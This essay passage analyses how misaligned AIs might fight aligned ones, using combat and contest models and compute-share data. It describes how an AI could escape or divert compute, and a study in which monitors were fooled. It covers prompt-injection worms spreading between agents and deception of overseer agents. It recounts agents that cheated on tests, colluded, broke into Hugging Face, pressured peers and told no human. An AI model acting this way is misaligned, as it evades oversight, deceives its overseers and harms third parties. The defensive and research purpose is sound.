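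Animals fight in both ways. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* describes battles fought as separate duels, in which spare members of the larger group wait, and battles in which the larger group gangs up on isolated opponents. Ant battles fit the square law in some studies but not others. Some military analysts use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise, which would require the outnumbered side to be about 32 times as effective.

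A battle between drone swarms over open ground would probably roughly follow the square law, as would an attempt to overwhelm a server with traffic. Numbers help less against a hidden enemy. If defenders search computers at random, they find fewer agents when there are fewer to find, which is the same reason the linear law also applies to unaimed fire. A hidden misaligned AI would be like a guerrilla force, able to see its targets while they search blindly for it.

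Both laws assume that losses are permanent, but a deleted agent can return from a backup within minutes. Deleting copies therefore achieves little unless the defender also takes away the chips or access they were using.

### Contests that the weaker side can win

Lanchester's laws leave no room for luck. Economists often use contest functions instead, which turn each side's effort into a chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, reviewed their use in the study of wars, lobbying, lawsuits, patent races and sport. In the most common version, a side with resources A facing a side with resources B wins with probability

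A^m / (A^m + B^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive resources are. When m is close to zero, the outcome is almost entirely chance, and when m is very large, the side with more resources almost always wins. The table shows the chance that the side with fewer resources wins.

| Share of resources | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 16% |

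When m is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources, as in Christiano's argument about influence. When m is lower, the smaller side's chance is greater than its share. A side with 10% of the resources could also have an even chance if it used them more effectively than the other side. It would have to be 3 times as effective if m is 0.5, 9 times if m is 1, and 81 times if m is 2.

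Nobody knows what m would be in a conflict between AIs, and it varies widely even among human wars. Estimates from battle records put it at about 0.7 for seventeenth-century Europe and about 3.4 for World War II. A side with 10% of the strength would win about 18% of the time at the lower estimate and 0.05% of the time at the higher one. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because the older one is based on numbers of soldiers and the newer one on ratings of combat power.

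Research is probably a contest with a low m, since a small laboratory sometimes makes a discovery first. A lawsuit in which the poorer side has better evidence is probably another. A bidding war for chips is near the other extreme, because the seller can take the higher offer.

Jia and colleagues also describe contests that can end in a draw. They add a constant s to the denominator, so with m = 1 the chance of winning becomes A / (s + A + B). If the misaligned side has 10 units, the aligned side has 90 and s is 100, the misaligned side wins 5% of contests, the aligned side wins 45%, and the remaining 50% are draws. A draw might mean that a misaligned AI survives for years in scattered hiding places without being able to take over.

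Another version uses the difference between the two sides' efforts rather than the ratio. It gives even a side that makes no effort some chance of winning, which is more realistic when the weaker side has places to hide and the stronger side is tired or lacks information.

### When one success is enough

A large share of compute is much less useful to defenders if the attacker needs to succeed only once. If a misaligned AI makes 300 independent attempts a month to break into a laboratory, each with a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300).

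An attacker with a tenth of the compute might manage only 30 attempts a month. Its chance of success in the first month falls to 26%, but after ten months it has also made 300 attempts and its chance is 95%. Having less compute delays the attacker but doesn't stop it. Defenders do better by making each attempt less likely to work. If they cut each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 0.01%, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds falls to about 3%.

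Break-ins and smuggling often resemble this model, but the attempts are rarely fully independent. The 1% might instead be the chance that the laboratory has a flaw the attacker knows how to use. If it has no such flaw, all 300 attempts will fail.

Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 4% chance of getting the attacker caught and permanently shut down, an attacker that keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught has a 20% chance of succeeding. If the chance of being caught on each attempt is 9%, its chance of succeeding falls to 10%. Defenders with more compute can watch more systems, so their share still matters if it helps them catch the attacker early.

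### How better algorithms shrink a lead

A lead in compute also loses value over time, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer chips. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then fitted the formula

C = k log F + b

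Here C is a model's capability, F is the compute used to train it, k is how much extra compute raises capability, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes trained with the same method, and attributed the remaining progress to a rise in b. Their central estimates were 0.168 for k and 0.297 a year for the rise in b. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

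At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in log 10 / log 6 years, or about 15 months. A developer with a hundredth would need about 31 months.

These figures are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement in efficiency to a fiftyfold improvement each year. At the fiftyfold rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute is only seven months behind, while with no improvement it never catches up. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which they could estimate for only three families of models. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large models, and didn't have enough data to test this.

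By the same estimates, ten times as much training compute raises a model's capability by only about 0.39 points on their scale, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A side with a tenth of its opponent's compute might therefore have AIs that are only somewhat less capable, but it could run far fewer of them, which would be the bigger problem.

The leader will normally keep improving too. If both sides use the same new algorithms, the one with ten times the compute is still ahead after 15 months, and the follower has matched only the leader's old model. That is enough to be dangerous if the old model could already design a plague, and it means the follower has caught up if the leader has paused. At Carlsmith's slower rate of algorithmic progress, a follower with a tenth of the compute would need a little over two years to catch up. A misaligned AI could do better still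 if it discovered a more efficient algorithm and kept it secret.

Leading developers don't currently keep their advantage in capability for long. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Anyone with enough chips can run an open model, so access to chips may limit an attacker more than access to a capable model.

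### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures compute in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many of these the five leading developers were using. The last column shows its central estimates divided by 16 million.

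| Developer, December 2025 | Central estimate | 90% range | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they used about 38% of the running chips. The rest did other work, such as running smaller developers' models, generating video, or choosing which posts and advertisements people see. The owners of much of that compute couldn't use it for defense at short notice, because they would first have to stop its existing work and install capable aligned AIs.

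A misaligned AI's share of compute depends on whose chips are counted. If it controlled all the chips of the biggest developer in the table, it would have 11% of the world's running chips but 28% of the chips used by the five developers. In a contest with m = 2, its chance of winning would be about 1.5% if everyone else's chips helped the defenders, and about 14% if only the other four developers' chips did.

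The leading developers' shares of compute also seem to be growing. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their compute in 2026, while the world total roughly tripled. In a simple projection, two companies that start with a combined 20% of the total and keep outgrowing it at that rate would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could continue without an extraordinary acceleration in the economy.

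Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That could make defense easier, since these five companies could cut off a misaligned AI from most of the world's AI compute. But an AI that secretly controlled one of these companies' systems might gain far more compute than it could by breaking into thousands of small firms.

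### What an escaped AI could obtain

At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, an escaped AI would have to pay about $2.8 billion a year to rent 160,000 chips, which is 1% of the world's chips running at the end of 2025. It would be hard to get that much money, or that many chips, without anyone noticing. To reach 5%, the AI would need 800,000 chips, more than SpaceXAI was using.

A share of 0.1% is easier to imagine. It amounts to 16,000 chips, or 2,000 of the eight-chip machines that cloud companies commonly rent out, and would cost about $280 million a year. Sellers could ask large customers who they are and what they're doing, but they would struggle to check everyone who rents a few machines. If each machine ran 20 copies, the AI would have 40,000 agents. Under the square law they would have no chance against the rest of the world's AIs, but they could make many attempts at a single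 break-in.

An escaped AI's share of the world's compute would probably shrink unless it kept finding new chips. The world total was tripling each year, so if the AI kept the same 16,000 chips, its share would fall from 0.1% to about 0.03% in a year. Sellers might also become more careful once they knew that an AI had escaped.

Cold Takes suggests that misaligned AIs could use bribes, threats or sincere promises to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property for them. The site would officially belong to a person, so the authorities might not realize that AIs were using it. The AIs could use it as a base for making money and buying more chips.

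### Starting on the developer's own machines

A misaligned AI may not need to escape to get compute. If it is its developer's main model, the company already runs it on an enormous number of chips and will give it more as its work becomes more valuable.

A model running on those chips isn't necessarily free to use them for its own ends. Answering customers' questions all day uses a lot of compute, but none of it helps with a takeover unless the model can divert some without anyone noticing. If it diverted 1% of the biggest developer's chips in the table above, it would have about 17,000, slightly more than $280 million a year would rent. It might do this by exaggerating how much compute a legitimate task needed. Cold Takes describes a more ambitious version, in which AIs exploit security flaws in the company's servers to appear to be hard at work while they use the data center as their headquarters.

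In early 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR published the results in full as its first Frontier Risk Report and summarized them in its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

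The agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had done anything egregious to gain long-term power, so the "motive" in its conclusion doesn't necessarily mean a wish to take over.

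A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned AI and trying to get past the company's monitors. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, just as they can read the reasoning of a model that has to write it out. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

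These findings are reassuring about the agents of early 2026, because the companies could have regained control of their own machines. But METR's stronger conclusions assume an active investigation or a determined effort at shutdown, so they depend on somebody at the company becoming suspicious. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

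A misaligned AI with a large share of compute inside one company could lose nearly all of it within hours, because most of the chips are in a limited number of data centers and the company can cut their power or erase the model. To keep its advantage in an open conflict, the AI would first have to secure other servers, gain control over the people who could shut it down, or become so useful that they hesitated to do so. Aligned AIs also depend on their owners' machines, but the owners have no reason to switch them off unless they mistake these AIs for the attacker or the attacker turns the AIs to its own side.

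## Attacks that spread from one AI agent to another

An attacker can turn aligned AIs to its own side by getting them to read the right text, without access to the machines they run on. A language model receives its owner's instructions, the web pages it looks up and the messages other agents send it as one stream of text. Developers train models to give some parts of that stream more authority than others, but nothing guarantees that a model will treat a document as information rather than as an order. If a clinic asks its agent to summarize a supplier's letter that contains an instruction to cancel next week's appointments, the agent might cancel them, even though a receptionist would ignore the instruction.

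Security specialists call this prompt injection. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI thinks the problem may never be fully solved. The text becomes an infectious jailbreak if it also makes the agent pass it on. The attacker then has to reach only the first agent. For example, the clinic's agent might copy the line into letters that the agents of pharmacies and insurers read.

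### The Agent Smith simulation

In the best-known early demonstration, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs. In each round, half the agents chose a picture from their albums and asked a partner about it, and the partner saved a copy. The researchers altered one picture, too slightly for a person to notice, so that agents tended to choose it and to produce harmful text when they saw it. Within 27 to 31 rounds, almost all the million agents were producing that text.

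The paper's summary describes this as the result of infecting a single agent, but in the million-agent run the researchers started with the picture in 1,024 albums to save computation. By their formula, starting from one agent would have taken at least 14 more rounds. That hardly weakens the result, since making the population a thousand times larger also adds only about 14 rounds. In runs with 256 agents, they did start with one, and the picture had reached nearly all of them by round 24.

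Their equation for the spread is

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here c is the fraction of agents carrying the picture, β is the chance that a carrier asking a question infects an uninfected partner, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses the picture in a given round, for example because newer pictures replace it in the album. The first term is halved because only the agents asking questions can infect other agents.

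When few agents are infected, a carrier on average infects β/2 agents per round and stays infected for 1/γ rounds. R0, the measure Buterin used for plagues, is therefore β/(2γ). If β is no more than 2γ, the infection dies out. Otherwise, it levels off at a fraction 1 − 2γ/β of the agents. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Kephart and White had earlier found a threshold for ordinary computer viruses that also depended on the rates of contact and cure.

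If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, each carrier infects four others, so R0 is 4. If one agent in a million carries the picture at the start, half of all agents carry it after about 47 rounds, and the share settles at 75%.

If the picture is just as infectious but agents recover faster, with γ at 0.5, R0 falls to 0.8. Even if 10% of the million agents are infected at the start, only about 1% are infected after 20 rounds and 0.05% after 50.

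The simulated agents met at random, which real agents don't do, and they ran on small models from 2023 that were easy to fool. When half the agents used one model and half used another, the attack still infected almost all of both kinds, though the picture was designed to work on both models.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) produced a similar spread with text alone. In a simulated town of 50 agents running on GPT-4o, every agent was infected after about 11 turns. The infection spread quickly at first and slowed as clean agents ran out. It reached every agent only when the message was designed to rank highly among an agent's memories. Otherwise, agents soon forgot the message and the number infected fell to zero, as the equation predicts when recovery is fast enough.

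### Tests on 2026 models

In the town, agents spoke to each other directly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested personal assistants that had private memories and no way to communicate except through the documents their users exchanged. An assistant read a contaminated report, stored the attacker's goal in its memory, and later wrote the goal into an unrelated document that somebody else's assistant read. The researchers ran this in 36 simulated workplaces and social groups of 3 to 12 people, with these average results:

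| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs in which it passed through at least four assistants in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% |

In larger groups of 30 assistants, each assistant infected early passed the goal to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, which is above the threshold. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the spread. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps.

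These attacks were expensive to develop. The researchers tuned the wording separately for each model, and needed 4,002 trial runs before the message spread reliably among assistants using GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. Every assistant in a group used the same model, so the results don't show how well one message would spread among assistants using different models.

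*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) studied messages that spread because agents agree to adopt and repeat them. If a carrier has a chance p of infecting each agent it meets, the message tends to spread when carriers meet more than 1/p others. The best messages succeeded about half the time, so two or three meetings per carrier would be enough. But harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones, and the content often changed along the way. After passing through several agents, one message about the supremacy of AI had become bland advice about keeping the system ready for human instructions. Such changes would be a serious problem for an attacker who wants thousands of agents to do one precise thing.

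More capable models weren't always less susceptible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every message and warned its partner, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Networks of deployed agents

OpenClaw is a program that lets people run their own AI agents, and more than 40,000 were in active use by April 2026. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked unmodified copies of it on a private network. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded, and some infections passed through five agents in turn. Running the agents in a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach, stopped the attack completely. None of the public configurations the researchers examined had switched on the controls that would have stopped the infection from spreading.

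Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) contains 9,247 posts with prompt injections. But Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found several attempts at self-spreading messages there, saw no sign that any had been very successful. Their own text-only messages also failed on a copy of the site they built, because agents distrusted posts from strangers and diluted the messages when repeating them.

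Moltbook's design may be more dangerous than its posts. Its agents fetch an instruction file from the same server every 30 minutes and follow it step by step, according to *Form Without Function* (2026). Anyone who gained control of that file could give all of them malicious instructions within half an hour, without one agent infecting another.

Harmful behavior can also spread when no outsider has planted it. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents shared information on an unauthorized message board. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that an outside investigation counted about 1,200 participants, about 700 of which joined the attack. In another case, OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure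 rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

Wu and colleagues at the technology company Tencent suggest that such episodes begin with one rare lapse that other agents then copy. To test part of this idea, they gave agents 20 tasks in three forms. Depending on the model, agents did something prohibited 0–5% of the time on the ordinary version, and 40–95% of the time when they inherited another agent's half-finished harmful work with a single instruction to continue. The latter rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when a user asked for the same harm directly. The researchers wrote the harmful histories with a modified model and gave them to the agents, so they didn't observe harmful behavior spreading from agent to agent on its own. But the result suggests that testing agents one at a time, on clean tasks, would miss much of the danger.

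### Defenses against spread

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the number of agents that each infected agent infects as the product of five factors: the rate of contact, the time the infected agent stays active, and the chances that the message arrives, works and persists. Suppose an infected agent contacts 10 agents a day for 4 days, and the three chances are 50%, 40% and 25%. It infects 10 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 2 others. Halving any two factors reduces that to 0.5, and an outbreak shrinks when each infected agent infects fewer than one other. Defenders can therefore stop an epidemic with several partly effective measures, provided that the same trick doesn't defeat them all.

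Cutting contact between agents is the simplest approach. The Tencent researchers found that two supposedly separate test environments could exchange messages under one common default setting, and that disabling the receiver's network connection prevented this. When Moltbook limited new agents in their first 24 hours, their actions fell by 88%. But such limits make agents less useful, since their usefulness depends largely on reading and sending information. Because a few widely read documents cause much of the spread, checking those first may disrupt less useful work than restricting every agent.

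Developers can also make each agent less susceptible, which lowers β. In *Mind Viruses*, a short paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas made them almost completely immune, even to messages the researchers had evolved to get past the warning. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an AI trained to attack the company's other models to teach them to resist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, the attacking AI succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which learned from its attacks, had six times fewer failures on direct prompt injections.

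Changes to the system around the models also help. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four such defenses cut the success rate of injections in a six-agent system from 31.2% to 4.2%. If the same proportional reduction applied at every step of a chain, an R0 of 4 would fall to about 0.5.

Faster recovery raises γ. In a version of the Agent Smith simulation with 128 agents, a defense in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) found and removed the harmful pictures within two or three rounds, even when a quarter of the agents were infected at the start. Recovery is harder when the infection survives outside the agent. After its owner wipes its memory, an assistant can pick up the same goal again from an old document, so defenders also have to clean shared files.

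A fourth approach is to release a protective message that spreads the same way as the attack. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 4 of 128 agents the ability to produce such a message. When one of them encountered the harmful picture, it made a harmless version that other agents were even more likely to choose and share. The method works if the cure converts infected agents faster than the attack converts cured ones. By round 50, no more than about 3% of agents were still misbehaving, compared with over 90% without the cure. But even with the cure, roughly 90% had been infected at some point, so it would come far too late if each agent needed only one chance to do serious damage.

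Warned agents did something similar in *Mind Viruses*, often persuading infected partners to delete the message. An aligned defender might not be allowed to spread a cure widely, though, because that would change other people's agents without their permission. Agents that readily accept cures from strangers would also be easy targets for attacks disguised as cures.

### Temporary capture and lasting change

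In these experiments, the harmful instruction was in a conversation, a memory file or a document, not in the model itself, and the same model would behave normally with clean files. A lasting change in an AI's goals would normally require new training. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) describes earlier research in which one model passed traits to another through training data that never mentioned them. If a developer trained its next model on the work of compromised agents, every copy of that model might have the same fault, although none of the experiments on spreading messages tested this.

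Capture takes resources from one side and gives them to the other. Suppose aligned AIs have 90 units of compute and misaligned ones have 10. If an infection captures a third of the aligned side's compute, the split becomes 60 to 40. In the contest with m = 2 described earlier, the misaligned side's chance of winning rises from 1.2% to 31%.

If the defenders clean their agents within a day, the chance falls back to 1.2%. A temporary capture therefore helps mainly when the attacker can do something irreversible in that day, such as copying itself out of a data center while the agents guarding it do nothing. If the change is lasting, the chance would be 31% in every later contest until developers noticed the fault and replaced the model. They would need a clean earlier version, and they might have to rely on people or other AIs to identify one.

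Misaligned agents read text too, so defenders could try to take control of them in return, though this would probably be harder. An aligned assistant has to read messages from strangers to do its job, while an attacker can choose what its agents read. A misaligned AI would also return to its own aims once the defenders' message was no longer in its context.

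## Persuasion and conformity among AI agents

An infectious message tricks an agent into following a stranger's instructions. A misaligned AI could also try to persuade other agents openly, by arguing with them or surrounding them with agents that already agree with it. If this worked, the aligned side could lose members without anyone tampering with them.

### Following the majority

People often go along with a group against their own judgment, and AI agents do too. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, Giordano De Marzo and colleagues tested this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". In a typical simulation, 50 agents running on the same model each supported one of the two opinions in a pair. One agent at a time saw a list of the others' opinions and chose again. The agents had no memory,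 couldn't see their own previous choices, and exchanged no arguments.

Nearly all the results fitted one formula for the chance that an agent picks the first opinion:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here m is the group's position, which runs from −1 when everyone supports the second opinion to 1 when everyone supports the first. β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own bias toward the first opinion. The function tanh converts any number to a value between −1 and 1, so P lies between 0 and 1. If β is 0, agents choose at random.

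Suppose the first opinion is the aligned one, β is 2 and h is 0.2. In a group of 50 agents, the formula gives these results:

| Agents with the aligned opinion | Chance that the next agent picks it | Support tends to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (10%) | 8% | fall |
| 10 (20%) | 17% | fall |
| 20 (40%) | 50% | rise |
| 25 (50%) | 69% | rise |
| 40 (80%) | 96% | rise |

Support for the aligned opinion rises when an agent's chance of picking it is higher than the share of agents who already hold it. In this example, the tipping point is between 14 and 15 supporters. A group that starts above it moves to almost unanimous support, while a group that starts below it settles at about 3 supporters, even though each agent would pick the aligned opinion 69% of the time if the others were evenly divided.

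### Why a group stays changed

De Marzo and colleagues then added "stubborn" agents, which never changed their opinion, and later removed them. Enough stubborn agents will push the group past its tipping point. The ordinary agents then keep the new opinion after the stubborn ones leave, because each one sees that nearly everyone else holds it. In the example above, about 20 stubborn agents could permanently change the opinion of a group of 50.

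In one experiment with Google's Gemma 3 27B model, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed the opinion of 50 ordinary agents from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification". On renewable energy, the group returned to its original opinion once the stubborn agents left, even when there were 225 of them, because the model's bias on that question was too strong for any other opinion to last. If β is 2, for example, a lasting change is possible only when the bias is weaker than about 0.27.

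A lasting change was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with a small ChatGPT model. De Marzo and colleagues report that in some cases fewer than one manipulator for every 10 agents in the group was enough. By their equations, so few manipulators can overturn a group's own preference only if both the preference and the pull of the majority are weak. With β at 2 and no preference, it would take about 10 stubborn agents to tip a group of 50.

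Stubborn agents can also help defenders. Once the group in the example has tipped, three stubborn aligned agents would be enough to bring it back, because the group's bias favors them. A developer could therefore protect a large group by including a few agents that ignore what the others think.

These experiments differ greatly from a conflict in which AIs might change sides. "Misaligned" here means that a group settled on the opposite of what it would have chosen if it had started evenly split, and one of the choices was between cats and dogs. The agents only stated opinions and did nothing harmful. They also had almost no information except other agents' votes, while a working agent usually has instructions, evidence and its own earlier work.

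### A group that recovered

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) gave agents a more realistic decision. Twelve agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had to dismiss a security alert or pass it on for human review. They met in pairs, remembered their last five encounters, and earned points for making the same choice as their partner. The researchers then replaced some of them with adversaries that always dismissed the alert.

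With five adversaries, the other seven agents dismissed a borderline alert about 68% of the time, almost exactly what Magistrali and Shani had predicted from the agents' behavior before the attack. When they replaced six adversaries with honest agents, average behavior returned to near its original level, whether the attack had lasted 5 rounds or 30. But in all four runs where they removed the adversaries without replacing them, the group later relapsed, with at least three-quarters of the agents choosing to dismiss.

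The two studies are compatible. Magistrali and Shani's agents responded less sharply to each other, so the group had only one position it could settle in, as Gemma did on renewable energy. Whether a change in a group's position lasts therefore depends on how strongly its members react to one another. Defenders can measure the strength of that reaction during normal operation, before an attack.

Arguments made the adversaries more effective. When a written policy forbade dismissing the alert, agents working alone almost never dismissed it, but dismissals increased when six adversaries voted and also gave persuasive reasons. Letting honest agents see each other's reasons had mixed results. On one borderline alert, three adversaries raised dismissals by 21 percentage points when the honest agents' reasons were hidden from each other, but had almost no effect when they were visible. On another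 alert, seeing each other's reasons made agents more willing to dismiss even without an attack, and the adversaries captured the group sooner.

### Persuasion, lies and threats

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well leading models could influence each other in conversation. In three of the five settings, one agent asked an overseer agent to approve something the overseer should have rejected, such as code with a security flaw. The researchers told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs in which it simply made the request. The table shows how many percentage points the approval rate rose.

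| Method | All runs | Runs in which the agent tried the method and kept to its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 19 | 18 |
| Deception | 31 | 36 |
| Coercion | 6 | 15 |

Part of each increase probably comes from the overseer having more chances to say yes, since the influencing agent could keep arguing after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the overseer's first decision. The persuasion included a false claim in 57% of those conversations, although the instructions prohibited false claims.

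Overseers usually recognized threats. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and usually stated that it had no bearing on their decision. They were much worse at resisting lies. An overseer can recognize a threat from its wording, but has to check a claim against other information to catch a lie. In the code reviews, overseers sometimes repeated the other agent's claims as fact even though that agent had no way of knowing whether they were true. Overseers' weakness against lies gives a misaligned AI another advantage over an aligned one, which would normally have to argue honestly.

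Lying also worked best when two agents negotiated a meeting time. The influencing agent got its preferred slot in 70% of runs when it lied, 36% when it used persuasion, and 3% when it negotiated fairly. However, 35% of the persuasion runs ended with no meeting, most often because Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered a compromise and the other agent turned it down.

In the last setting, two agents worked on an AI safety research project, and one secretly tried to steer the other in an unproductive direction. This raised the share of agents that changed course by 21 percentage points on average, and by more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to steer another copy of itself. If developers hand alignment research to teams of agents, one misaligned member could waste much of the team's effort without touching the team's files.

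These agents were following instructions, so the results measure what models can do to each other, not what they are inclined to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 95% of the time when told to coerce an overseer. But ordinary commercial training might make models more willing to deceive, because companies want agents that can negotiate. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that fabrications per game more than quadrupled when researchers rewarded models only for changing other models' beliefs. Penalizing dishonest tactics while guiding models toward honest ones worked best, though it was still hard to make a model both persuasive and honest.

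Malicious agents may influence other agents even without such training. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* found that ordinary agents picked up antisocial traits after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents.

### The Hugging Face message board

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents drawing each other into serious wrongdoing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that include their private reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research; both are AI safety organizations.

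OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone and break into a program through one particular weakness. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on July 8 one of them found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting, and by July 13 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way.

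The agents soon learned how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But a paper they had read about the test led them to expect a grader that would fail them for getting the answers this way. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the grader they expected, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how that grader worked.

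Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined quickly, though some may have moved on soon afterward.

### How the agents were recruited

Most agents seem to have needed little persuasion, because they already wanted what the attack might provide. The investigators had an AI analyst classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. They couldn't check the analyst's work in detail.

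| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Seeing others take part also made it easier for agents to ignore the rules. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

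Agents used much more pressure when they wanted another agent to make a sacrifice, such as running an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task but help the others learn something about the grader. One agent with a large budget coordinated much of this work, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had little budget left or that believed the grader would fail them anyway.

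One such agent still had plenty of budget and was reluctant to give up its chance of success. The others sent it a message urging it to go ahead, which included the words "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", and it agreed, concluding that its own prospects might already be close to zero. Another promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A third agent told it that the results would "save hundreds" and asked it to honor its commitment, and it apparently did. Giving up a test score is a much smaller sacrifice than dying for a cause, but these agents did act against their own assigned goals for the benefit of the group.

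### Who refused, and who told a human

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part at all. It saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face and called this malicious activity. A second agent had gained the power to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to use it for ethical reasons, but it continued the attack in other ways.

In a third case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that issued the veto had still been willing to help break into a company. It had found the stolen Hugging Face passwords and discovered the first way in.

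No agent alerted a human. The investigators searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. One thought it wasn't its task to report exposed passwords, and others saw no easy way to reach a human and didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

The agents' silence about the attack weakens the hope that some AIs in a mixed population would voluntarily expose a plot. The agents often recognized that the attack was wrong, so better knowledge of the rules would probably not have been enough to make them report it. Developers could give agents an obvious way to contact a person and train them to use it, which would at least address the reasons these agents gave for staying silent.

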